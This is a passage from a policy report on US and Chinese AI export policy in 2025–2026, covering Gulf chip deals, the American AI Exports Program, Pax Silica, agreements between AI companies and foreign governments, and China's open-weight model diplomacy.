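Nobody can say how much smuggling the caps would have prevented or how many buyers they would have driven away. The only evidence is what governments and companies said and planned over four months, and much of it came from people with something to gain.

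The best-known example of the caps pushing a country towards Huawei is weak. On 19 May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that Huawei's Ascend chips would power a national AI programme. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, cited the news to justify scrapping the diffusion rule. The minister's office soon retracted the remarks about Huawei, and the company told Fortune that it had not sold any Ascend chips in Malaysia. The episode shows that a tier 2 government was at least considering Huawei, but not that the caps were the reason.

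Tier 2 countries did look for alternatives, as critics had predicted, but they did so without the caps. By mid-2026, dozens of governments were funding sovereign AI projects. The rule may have frightened some of them into starting, but other American actions and the governments' own ambition were evidently enough to prompt projects on this scale.

The problem that the rule addressed outlasted it. In 2026 the Commerce Department considered new rules that would also require the largest buyers to invest in American infrastructure, which the Biden rule had not done. The department denied that it was reviving the old system, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) compares the controls of November 2026 with the Biden rule, which they repealed. The five countries newly singled out for licences under those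 controls, including Malaysia, had all been in tier 2. Malaysia's data centre builders, whose projects take years to pay back, had faced a cap in January 2025, no cap from that May, and a licence requirement from November 2026.

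## US partnerships that offer access to AI, 2025–2026

On 15 May 2025, two days after the Commerce Department dropped the Biden administration's caps on AI chip exports, President Trump and the president of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced a plan in Abu Dhabi for the largest AI campus outside the United States. To keep other countries from turning to China, the Trump administration negotiated chip deals with Gulf governments, started a programme to help American companies sell complete AI systems abroad, and brought friendly countries into a supply chain group called Pax Silica. Partners had considerable influence over what they received but little say in whether Washington could change the terms later.

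### The bargain in the Gulf

The planned Abu Dhabi campus would cover 10 square miles and have 5 gigawatts of data centres. G42, an AI company backed by the Emirati state, is building it and will run it with American partners, according to the U.S. Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The two governments reserved the computing power for the largest American cloud companies and other approved providers, which could serve nearly half the world's population from there.

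The UAE pays for its access partly by investing in the United States. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (2025), from the UAE's ambassador in Washington, lists investments in data centres, energy systems, chip factories and critical minerals. The UAE may be further along in making these investments than the United States is in providing access. According to Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown*, G42 has built four times as much computing capacity in the United States as in the UAE, though it might have built some of the US capacity without an agreement.

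Republicans and Democrats in Congress both worried about Emirati ties with China. In the May announcement, the UAE promised to prevent diversion of the chips and to work with Washington on checking who rents them. The New Arab reported, from unnamed sources, that American officials would probably also ban Chinese technology from the campus and restrict the hiring of Chinese nationals there. These limits concern only the campus, and Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) found no visible concession on the UAE's wider relationship with Beijing, even after Washington loosened its controls further in July 2026.

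### What has arrived in the Gulf

In May 2025, MEED's *US and UAE agree 5GW artificial intelligence campus* cited reports of a pending deal for as many as 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips, and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, spoke of 600,000 over three years. But US law still required a licence for every sale, and officials were slow to grant them, reportedly holding back until they had pressed the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced approval of the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each for Humain and the UAE's G42, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements.

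The approvals also came after the UAE's national security adviser paid about $500 million for a stake in a cryptocurrency company founded by relatives of Trump and of his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. Just Security suggests that such ties may have helped the Emirates but does not show that they did.

The approval was less of a break with the Biden rule than it appears from the rule's national cap alone. G42 was approved for 35,000 GB300s, more than two and a half times the roughly 13,200 that the cap would have allowed the whole UAE through 2027. But the rule would also have let a company that passed its security certification install about 270,000 H100s in the UAE by the end of 2026. G42's 35,000 GB300s equal roughly 130,000 H100s. It is unclear whether G42 would have passed the certification.

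| Country | Hoped for in 2025 | Approved by Washington | Known to be in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Up to 500,000 chips | 35,000 GB300s in November 2025, no fixed limit from July 2026 | A "first batch" by July 2026, two 100-megawatt buildings enclosed by August |
| Saudi Arabia | 600,000 chips over three years | 35,000 GB300s in November 2025 | Nvidia and AMD systems in use |
| Qatar | – | Up to 300,000 chips through 2028, agreed in November 2026 | – |

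On 14 July 2026 the Commerce Department moved the UAE into the same export category as long-standing NATO allies. Emirati companies such as G42 could then buy advanced chips without a licence, and the security conditions attached to earlier licences no longer applied. Just Security argued that the administration had given away control over compute for very little, and called that control one of the most valuable US assets. Emirati officials had reportedly promised that G42 would become mostly American-owned, but made no new security commitments. A November rule partly reversed the change.

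Construction lags behind the announcements but is well under way. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco, SoftBank and OpenAI. In August 2026 an executive at Khazna, which is putting up the buildings and has an obvious interest in reporting progress, said that two 100-megawatt halls were enclosed and that customers would get their capacity that year (Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026)). In late October, The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) still described progress on the first phase as unclear and the later phases as plans on paper. Just Security estimates that 35,000 GB300s use about 100 megawatts, so G42's original approval would fill one of the two halls, or 2 percent of the 5-gigawatt campus.

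The war with Iran has made the AI partnership between the US and the UAE riskier for both sides. Iranian missiles and drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, and the next month the Iranian military released a video threatening the Stargate campus. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the Emiratis are redrawing the campus as a network of smaller sites, some of them underground and with air defences. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the new plan. Large training runs work best when the chips sit close together, so spreading them out would reduce performance as well as raise costs. According to an analysis in Just Security, a six-month delay, 10 percent higher construction costs (excluding computing equipment) and a modest war insurance premium would probably push returns on a UAE data centre below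 those in the United States. The data centres have so far become targets, although some observers had thought the Gulf states were buying American AI partly to secure American protection.

Saudi Arabia is further from its original targets, but its systems are running. Humain launched a cloud service on Nvidia chips in the late summer of 2026 and also uses AMD systems, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle* (2026). In May 2025 Humain had planned up to 500 megawatts of Nvidia capacity within five years. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that the company announced an expansion of 84 megawatts and about 27,000 chips in October 2026, with 50 of the megawatts for an unnamed American customer.

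Qatar's agreement of 23 November 2026 states most clearly how chips will be divided. Washington will authorise up to 100,000 for the national AI company, QAI, and up to 200,000 for American-run data centres in Qatar, according to the U.S. Commerce Department's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Security rules cover physical access, remote access and customer identity, and BIS will monitor compliance. The department did not specify the type of chip. If all of them were GB300s, Qatar's total would be about 23 times its cap under the Biden rule. Qatar had already agreed in May 2025 to an economic partnership that the department values at at least $1.2 trillion, including investment in the United States.

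### The American AI Exports Program

American officials put a year of high-level work into the Emirati agreements before Trump's visit and can't do the same for dozens of countries at once, according to the Washington think tank IFP. The American AI Exports Program is a way to reach other countries with less diplomatic work. Trump created it by executive order on 23 July 2025. The order, quoted by CyberScoop, aims to "ensure that American AI technologies, standards, and governance models are adopted worldwide". In *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies*, the White House promised loans, loan guarantees and technical assistance to chosen sellers.

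Groups of companies offer "full-stack" AI packages together. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) requires each package to have five layers: hardware and cloud services, data pipelines, AI models, security, and applications. For a health ministry, that could mean rented chips, tools to clean and label patient records, a language model, protection against hackers, and a program that drafts referral letters. The group must be able to supply the whole package, but a customer can buy just part of it.

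The rules on American content are demanding. The agency presumes that a package's American content serves the national interest if at least 51 percent of the value of its hardware is American, counted mainly by where manufacturing takes place. If the hardware costs $100 million and $60 million of that pays for chips made in Taiwan and memory made in South Korea, American content is at most 40 percent, which is below the threshold. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, so many packages could fall short. Officials decide case by case, without a scoring formula, and can select a package that falls short or reject one that meets the threshold.

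The rules on ownership are stricter. No member, subcontractor or local partner may be Chinese or under Chinese control, and no package may include an open-weight model from a Chinese developer. The owner of a closed model must be at least 51 percent American. A foreign open-weight model from a friendly country can qualify if an American company deploys and supports it. In exceptional cases a foreign "national champion" can supply the main hardware or the model, but only in its home country. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from the Berlin think tank GPPi, gives the example of the French developer Mistral, which could supply the model in a package for France but not for its neighbours. This exception partly answers an earlier complaint by the Atlantic Council that the programme seemed to shut out foreign companies altogether.

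Groups chosen for the programme get introductions to foreign governments, priority in export licence reviews and referrals for federal financing, but no guarantee of a licence, a loan or a customer. The money available is also modest next to what the industry spends. IFP puts the combined lending capacity of the two agencies likely to finance the programme at about $305 billion over six years, for all their work in every sector. In 2026 alone, the big American cloud companies expected to invest $650 billion in AI.

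Groups of companies had submitted 78 applications by the deadline at the end of June 2026. IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reports that David Fogel, a Commerce official, called this three times the department's estimate, though other officials warned that they lacked the staff to follow up. Former Commerce officials had expected far more applications, according to a Politico report that GPPi cites. On 16 November the department chose 33 groups. Several companies lead more than one group, so Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* counts only 19 different lead companies.

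One of them is the business software company Salesforce. Its package runs on its own cloud service, uses its own models alongside those of other companies, and offers AI agents for office work (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). Salesforce says that governments in more than 30 countries already use its technology. In *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) urge the administration to use the programme as a tool of economic statecraft, because it could otherwise approve deals that companies would have made anyway. American companies already accounted for more than half of the investment in AI data centres outside the United States in 2025, before the programme had made any selections. IFP recommends concentrating on contested markets such as Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia, where a cheap loan or insurance against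 political risk could determine whether an American or a Chinese supplier wins the contract.

Applications for a second phase opened on 30 November 2026. In this phase, companies can apply for help with a particular foreign deal and need to supply only the layers the customer wants.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, covers the inputs to AI as well as the finished products. Its members contribute to the supply chain, from minerals to data centres. Japan and South Korea make chips or chipmaking tools, Australia has minerals, and the UAE and Qatar have energy and money. At least three members have committed money from their sovereign wealth funds, according to the Atlantic Council. Members can also use a "concierge" service that helps them buy American AI.

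The group grew quickly. India signed in February 2026, and the Atlantic Council counted eleven signatory states that spring. India, Singapore and the UAE had all resented their place in the second tier of the Biden rule, so the invitation itself was worth something to them. Germany and the EU joined in June. That month The National listed 21 members, counting the EU as one. They included the Netherlands, which had earlier declined to sign despite repeated American requests and mattered more than most members because of ASML. A wider group of 35 countries signed a separate declaration on the opportunities of AI the same month. Taiwan, which makes the chips, takes part without having signed.

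Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who runs Pax Silica, argues that governments should see AI more as an opportunity than as something to restrict. His practical offers include Pax Pass, a scheme to speed up customs for AI-related goods that members ship through Panama. The State Department launched it in August 2026, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026).

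Members' obligations in return are less clear. On 15 November 2026 the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and the United Kingdom signed the San Francisco Declaration, whose text Tulsa Today printed in full. They defined "sensitive technologies" as those whose theft or transfer would give hostile actors a military, intelligence or economic advantage, and "critical infrastructure" as including the ports, networks and energy systems that AI supply depends on. They called protecting both a shared endeavour and resolved to set up working groups, five of which have been proposed so far. The declaration contains no deadlines, spending commitments or penalties, and no promise that anyone will receive chips. It refers to cooperation in enforcing "our respective policies", which leaves each government to write its own export rules.

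Neither the EU nor any of its member states signed. Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration* says the real test is whether members get better access to chips, minerals and energy infrastructure. The definitions could still matter, because once governments agree on which technologies are sensitive, American officials can more easily ask them to stop a particular sale. Such an agreement is also easier to sign than the secret understanding Washington reached with the Netherlands and Japan in 2023, because no one has to give up any business yet.

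The declaration doesn't name China, and members have good reason not to. According to the Hindustan Times, China processes about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, and its suspension of some export controls on them runs only until 10 January 2027. The Atlantic Council doubts that Australia and India can meet the group's mineral needs and wants the group to pay for refineries in mineral-producing countries that aren't members. Beijing still saw the declaration as a move against China. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the group an "exclusive small circle" that politicises AI supply.

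Joining Pax Silica can also be unpopular at home. In the Philippines, a member since at least June, tens of thousands of people protested against a planned Pax Silica technology hub about the size of 3,000 football fields (Maxwell 2026, *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*).

### What buyers can negotiate

A government that wants American AI has the most room to negotiate where the equipment is located and who runs it. It can ask for data centres on its own territory and for confidential computing, in which the hardware keeps data encrypted from the operator during processing. IFP recommends offering both to governments worried about sovereignty, along with tools that let them test American models for themselves. Buyers can propose local companies for installation, training and maintenance. A country with a strong AI developer can try to have that company accepted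 as the national champion in its package, and a rich country can offer investment in exchange for chips, as the Gulf states did.

Other terms are fixed. A buyer can't add a Chinese company or a Chinese open-weight model to a package, although many governments and companies like those models because they are cheap to run. To get large numbers of chips, it must accept American checks on customers. Above all, it cannot negotiate its way out of needing an export licence, because BIS sets the rules and can change them.

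Confidential computing can stop an American cloud company from reading a ministry's data, but it can't stop the company from switching the service off. IFP recommends American-run cloud services for countries that are not close allies partly because the operator can "revoke access if necessary", but this power also worries the buyer.

### Deference or dependence on softer terms

The administration argues that everyone gains from these partnerships because buyers get the best technology, American companies get the scale that pays for the next generation, and the world builds its AI systems on "American technology, standards, and values", as an official put it in a U.S. Commerce Department statement. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes the Gulf approvals as part of a "compute diplomacy" and as a precedent for how Washington can regulate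 such partnerships. The Emiratis and Qataris asked for chips voluntarily, and GPPi, though critical, concedes that American packages would be superior to what others can sell.

GPPi describes two readings of the exports programme. In the first, Washington has no clear plan, reacted to the popularity of Chinese open-weight models, and has departments that still disagree about whether to promote exports or control them. In the second, the programme is an aggressive tool of trade policy, which Washington could use to make access to restricted chips depend on buying everything else from American companies, or to demand concessions on unrelated matters. GPPi thinks the truth is somewhere in between. It advises European governments to decide where in the AI stack they can accept depending on others, and to consider helping companies such as Nokia, SAP and Siemens join the American groups as suppliers.

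Critics in Washington have raised opposite concerns. Just Security objects that the UAE received too much. IFP worries that some partners would feel they were giving up too much, since most countries "want American technology, but not American dependency". It advises officials to stop talking about dominance abroad. Four months after the July rule, the department announced the Qatari deal, saying the deal secured "America's status as the world's leading SI power".

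Both complaints can be right, because the partners have different alternatives. The UAE has cheap energy, a lot of capital and long-standing ties with China, so the theory of leverage predicts that it would get good terms. A poorer country without these advantages has to choose from what is offered. Saudi Arabia is also keeping its options open, and Humain agreed in 2026 to develop AI with Mistral as well as with American companies.

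The best evidence of how far Washington has bound itself is from November, when membership in a US partnership did not protect Singapore or the UAE from a change that Washington made alone. Both countries signed the San Francisco Declaration as "aligned partners" on the 15th. On the 16th, in a single rule, the Commerce Department required licences for advanced chips bound for Singapore and reimposed a licence requirement on the UAE. The rule didn't break the declaration, which had not promised any chips, and the department had a serious reason for it, because Chinese companies were using American chips abroad.

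The partnerships are conditional access, judged by who agreed to the terms and who can change them. They are closer to dependence on softer terms than to deferential influence. Equipment that a partner already owns is the exception. The US government can use licensing to stop the next shipment to G42 or Humain, and American companies can refuse repairs and software, but the chips already in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh will keep working for some years. So the split of chips in Qatar's agreement matters more to its independence than the total. Its national company will own or control at most a third, and American companies will run the rest.

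## Agreements between AI companies and governments, 2023–2026

An American company that runs a data centre abroad must obey the US government, but it also sets its own terms. Since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed agreements directly with foreign governments on subjects ranging from school lessons to food imports. Cloud companies have sold European governments services meant to ease concerns about American control. A government that accepts these offers depends on both the company and the US government, either of which can end the service.

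### What a company can offer or refuse

Governments accept a cloud or AI company's terms of service like any other customer, and the company can enforce those terms against them. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off a unit of Israel's defence ministry from some cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft (2025) cited its standard terms, which prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft promises customers not to look at their content, so its staff had examined only the company's own records, such as financial statements and emails. That promise protects governments but makes the terms hard to enforce.

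Companies also choose which countries to serve, and they can withhold a single product from a market, as Meta did with its multimodal models in the EU. They can offer or postpone investment, adapt a model to a country's language, or run it on chips inside the country so that data stays there.

Abu Dhabi's government accepted several of these offers in November 2026. It is working with OpenAI to translate some of its regulations into a form software can process, so AI can help officials check applications for permits and certificates. The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models will run on computers in the UAE, that officials will make the final decisions, and that a first pilot already handles food imports. Another company's model could probably process the translated rules too, but Abu Dhabi would have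 to test and retrain everything around it. The longer officials work this way, the more losing access would hurt the emirate.

### OpenAI for Countries

OpenAI started its country programme in May 2025 for governments that wanted their own version of Stargate, its data centre project in the United States. OpenAI (2025) offered to help build data centres in partner countries, provide their citizens with a customised ChatGPT, and raise a fund for start-ups with local and OpenAI money. Partners would invest in expanding Stargate, and OpenAI would coordinate the deals with the US government.

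According to a separate security document, OpenAI must directly approve anyone who gets access to its models or systems. It also reviews each new model before deployment, because some may be too risky for certain locations. A country could therefore host a Stargate data centre and still not receive OpenAI's newest model. The company's guiding principles include building an international coalition for American-built AI and keeping the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America.

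Eleven countries had signed up by January 2026, each on different terms, according to RTÉ. By then the programme, headed by former British finance minister George Osborne, was moving towards services. In *How countries can end the capability overhang*, Osborne (2026) warned that countries using AI only for simple tasks would fall behind, and offered help with education, health, job training, disaster response and cybersecurity. The first partners in the education scheme include Estonia, Greece, Jordan, Kazakhstan and the UAE.

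Agreements between AI companies and governments can commit the two sides to very little. OpenAI's November 2026 memorandum with Chile contains no promise to invest or buy anything, and a joint task force will decide what to do. OpenAI says the US Commerce Department's AI exports programme supports the partnership, so even a modest training scheme for civil servants has US government backing.

The data centres have been harder to deliver. OpenAI does not necessarily own the sites named Stargate. In Narvik, in northern Norway, the British cloud company Nscale and the Norwegian industrial group Aker expected to own the site equally and install 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway*. OpenAI planned to rent some of the capacity but never signed a contract. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reported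 that Microsoft agreed in April 2026 to rent 30,000 chips there instead. ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?* gives 2027 as the starting date.

OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025) proposed running models on 8,000 chips at Nscale's British sites, later rising to as many as 31,000. The models would be used for public services, banks and national security work in which the location of the computers matters. In April 2026 OpenAI paused the project until "the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" were in place, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026) identifies the regulation as Britain's copyright rules for AI.

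OpenAI's decision to hold back an investment while naming a law it disliked looks like pressure on the British government, but the company was also cutting its spending before a planned stock market listing, and electricity in Britain is expensive. Microsoft later left another Nscale project, in Loughton near London, which was to have 23,040 Nvidia chips. It gave no reason, though grid officials reportedly did not expect to supply the site until the 2030s, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Reportedly Pulls the Plug on UK Supercomputer Unveiled During Trump's Visit*. Google has reportedly agreed to take capacity at a different Nscale site in west London.

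### Anthropic's memoranda

Anthropic's agreements deal mainly with research and public services. In its memorandum with Australia, signed on 1 April 2026, the company agreed to work with the country's AI Safety Institute. Anthropic (2026) also announced partnerships worth A$3 million with Australian research institutions. It promised that any future operations in the country would meet the government's expectations for data centres, and said it would explore investing in computing and energy, according to w.media's *Australia signs AI MoU with Anthropic, flags data centre investment* (2026).

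The Australian Government most wanted investment from Anthropic. Its released briefing for ministers, *Meeting with Mr Dario Amodei* (2026), lists encouraging investment and operations "in line with our national interest" as the first aim of the meeting with Anthropic's chief executive. The memorandum records only a "shared understanding and intent" (Australian Government, 2026).

Rwanda signed a three-year memorandum with Anthropic covering health, education and the public sector. Anthropic will support the health ministry's plans to eliminate cervical cancer and reduce malaria and maternal deaths. Rwanda probably has less bargaining power than Australia, which can offer sites and energy for data centres.

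### Sovereign clouds and whose law applies

A "sovereign cloud" is a cloud service whose provider promises to keep a customer's data and operations under local law. SAP, Germany's largest software company, and OpenAI announced one for German public authorities in September 2025. The plan includes 4,000 chips in Germany, according to The Decoder's *SAP and OpenAI plan to launch an AI platform*. SAP's subsidiary Delos Cloud would run the service on Microsoft's Azure technology. SAP also offers its software on Amazon's separate European Sovereign Cloud, for which Amazon has promised to invest €7.8 billion in the EU, according to Constellation Research's *SAP fleshes out EU digital sovereignty push with OpenAI, AWS* (2025).

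When an official in Berlin uses the German service to summarise a file, German and EU law apply because a German company runs the computers in Germany. US law applies to Microsoft and OpenAI because they are American companies, and US export controls apply to the chips. The CLOUD Act, a US law, allows American authorities to demand data that American companies hold, even if the data is stored abroad. The German ministry is therefore safest if Microsoft supplies the technology but never holds the data. Amazon's European cloud lacks this protection because Amazon is an American company. Under either arrangement, an American supplier could still withdraw its software or model.

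### The study of 775 data centres

International law lets a state claim authority over what happens on its territory and over what its own companies do abroad. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) estimated how far the second principle extends American authority over data centres in other countries.

The researchers searched 193 countries with an AI search tool, searched by hand where it found nothing clear, and checked every entry themselves. They found 775 existing or planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion, with data up to the third quarter of 2024. They counted a company as the operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services there. They started from a list of well-known companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Huawei, then checked whether each was operating the site or had only supplied money or hardware. They recorded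 ownership separately, as public, private or mixed. Their figure for the American share therefore measures who runs data centres, which may differ from who owns the chips.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese, including inside China | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Other host-country company | 10% | 11% | 19% |
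| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| No known operator | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies ran fewer than a fifth of the projects but nearly half of the investment, because they ran the largest ones. The researchers combined this with a market research estimate that 54 percent of the world's capacity is in the United States:

0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 = 0.76

By this estimate, Washington could claim authority over about 76 percent of the world's compute, either because it is in the United States or because an American company runs it. The researchers put the figure for AI data centres alone at up to 80 percent. Epoch AI's newer count of AI chips gives a similar result. It places 72 percent of chips in the United States and 18 percent outside both the United States and China. Applying the 56 percent share of AI investment to that 18 percent brings the total to about 82 percent.

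The figure is imprecise because more than half of the projects have no known operator, investment is only a rough guide to computing capacity, and Chinese projects are hard to find in public sources. The standard search question also mentioned partnerships with large companies, which may have turned up more projects run by large American ones. These problems could make the American share too high or too low. If American companies ran the projects with unknown operators as often as they ran the others, their share of investment would be about 75 percent instead of 48.

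A legal claim on an operator does not guarantee Washington control, because the host government can make a competing claim, and Richardson and colleagues expect that Washington would usually have to negotiate. But such a claim can affect chips that are already installed, while an export licence mainly helps Washington control the next shipment. The claim also gives Washington a second source of leverage if other countries learn to do without American chips. Countries such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa have large projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator, so Washington would have to rely more on export controls or agreements there.

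### The prosecutor's email account

On 6 February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, over the court's actions against the United States and Israel. Khan then lost his Microsoft email account. In May the Associated Press reported, citing ICC staff, that Microsoft had cancelled the address and Khan had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider (article reproduced on the Nexa mailing list, 2025).

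Microsoft replied that it had been in touch with the court throughout the process that led to the official's "disconnection", and that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the ICC. Both versions can be true, since Khan could lose his account while the court kept its contract. Who decided to disconnect him remains disputed. Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC* reports that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, repeated the denial, but that the company would not explain what "disconnection" meant.

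A Microsoft representative later told a British parliamentary committee that the decision had been the ICC's. The company then apologised for an inaccuracy and asked the committee to correct the record. It still maintains that the court decides which users have access, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*.

For other governments, the reason the account was closed may matter more than who closed it. American sanctions generally bar American companies from serving a listed person, so Microsoft would have had little choice but to close the account if the court had refused to. No comparable order covered the court as a whole, and it kept its service. Europeans worried about a "kill switch" can cite the case as evidence that Washington can cut off an individual whose service is provided under an institution's contract, but it does not show that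 a company would cut off an entire institution.

### Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned companies

In September 2025 Anthropic restricted access to its models more than American rules required. It already barred users in China, but Chinese companies were reaching its models through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to any organisation controlled by companies from unsupported regions such as China, wherever it operates, including any business that those companies own more than 50 percent of, directly or indirectly. A Singapore company with a 60 percent Chinese owner would lose access even if all its staff and customers were in Singapore.

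The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* names ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the companies the ban could affect. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force companies to share data and help intelligence services. It also feared that Chinese developers would train their own models on its models' answers, a method called distillation, and then compete with American companies.

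Security does not fully explain Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned companies, because the second reason is commercial as well as strategic. But Anthropic was also turning away paying customers, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already publicly called for technology sanctions on China, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025). The ban's effect is also uncertain. The absence of American services such as ChatGPT has encouraged Chinese companies to develop their own models, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). Chinese buyers with a good domestic model lose little, while a Singapore company that had built its products on Anthropic's models would have to rebuild them.

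### How independent the companies are

One view is that American AI companies are extensions of the US government. OpenAI coordinates its country deals with Washington and asks partners to invest in America, while Washington promotes American companies' foreign sales through its AI exports programme. A critic quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI's Stargate plans to sell 'democratic AI' to the world* compares OpenAI's likely strategy to that of the cloud companies, which gave customers generous credits until they were locked in. The relationship is clearer in China, where Segal has little doubt that the Communist Party is in command of the companies, even when their interests differ from the state's.

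Others point out that American companies have their own interests and the means to pursue them. Private investment in AI in the United States exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the government spent about $3.3 billion on non-military AI research in fiscal 2025. Microsoft restricted its services to the defence ministry of a close American ally. OpenAI paused a British project that the two governments had celebrated during Trump's state visit. From late 2025, Anthropic was in dispute with the Pentagon over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons.

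The Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk while the US military was using its Claude model in operations in Iran. Segal sees this as an apparent attempt to punish the company and intimidate others. The dispute shows that a company can resist its own government, but that doing so can hurt the company. In June 2026, when the government used a legal requirement instead, Anthropic withdrew two models for all users worldwide.

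The evidence therefore suggests that AI companies have limited independence from the US government. They can refuse customers whom the government would let them serve, and sometimes they refuse the government itself, but they cannot keep supplying a foreign customer once US law forbids it. This independence gives foreign governments little protection and sometimes adds restrictions beyond those in US law. Competition between companies helps foreign governments more. When OpenAI did not take the capacity in Narvik, Microsoft did, although that left Norway with another American tenant.

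## China's offers and restrictions, 2023–2026

Chinese developers publish the weights of most of their best AI models, so other governments can download them for free and use them without the risk that an American company will switch them off. Beijing has built a diplomatic campaign around this openness, with training places and an international organisation in Shanghai. Over the same years, it has also come to use export controls much as Washington does. In October 2025 it claimed authority over foreign goods that contain tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths, and a year later it proposed requiring licences for exports of advanced AI models.

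### Sovereignty as a selling point

President Xi Jinping launched the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, the same month BIS closed the gaps in its chip controls. The initiative asked states to "respect other countries' national sovereignty" when they supply AI abroad, according to The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). A Chinese position paper for the UN in July 2026 added that every country may choose its own path of digital development. This position appeals to governments that resented American caps and conditions, and it suits Beijing, which dislikes foreign criticism of its internet controls. Neither the initiative nor the position paper binds China to supply anything.

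Xi made more practical offers in Shanghai in July 2026. China will provide developing countries with 5,000 training places over five years (an average of 1,000 a year), set up AI application centres with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Arab League, and give 30 countries access to its weather warning system, MAZU, according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026). The sums are tiny compared with the Gulf chip deals, but most of these countries had no prospect of such a deal.

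### Open-weight models and their users

Moonshot AI, a Beijing developer, released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, just before Xi's speech. In August it ranked third on the Vals Index, a comparison of leading models, behind two of Anthropic's. It cost much less to run than its American rivals. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that Beijing's bid to lead on AI rules would gain little support without models like this.

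The number of people who use Chinese models is hard to estimate. The Next Web reported, using figures from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, that Alibaba's Qwen family had more than three billion downloads in six months, against 418 million for Google's Gemma and 227 million for Meta's Llama across 2026. Chatham House cites a South China Morning Post figure of nearly one billion Qwen downloads in total. The two Qwen figures can't both be right unless they count different things. Downloads are a poor guide to use in any case, since one company's servers may fetch the same model thousands of times. The more than 300,000 models that developers have built on top of Qwen are better evidence.

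Actual use of Chinese models has also grown, though less dramatically. *Diffuse and Democratize* (Masoud, 2026) cites an analysis by the research organisation RAND, which found that their share of global use rose from about 3 percent to about 13 percent after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The gains were largest in developing countries and countries with close ties to China, and smaller among American allies. Governments that build national models have been slower to switch. In the CNAS count, most of those that disclose a base model used Llama.

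China exports far less hardware. Huawei has begun linking as many as 8,192 of its Ascend 950 chips into a single system, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), but Chinese buyers want most of what it can make. Chinese companies have exported ordinary cloud services and telecoms networks for longer and on a larger scale. The legal scholars Erie and Streinz, whom Masoud cites, describe a "Beijing Effect" in which countries that buy Chinese networks also adopt Chinese-style rules, such as keeping data at home and giving the police access to telecoms systems. They stress that many of these governments actively seek such rules.

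### The World AI Cooperation Organization

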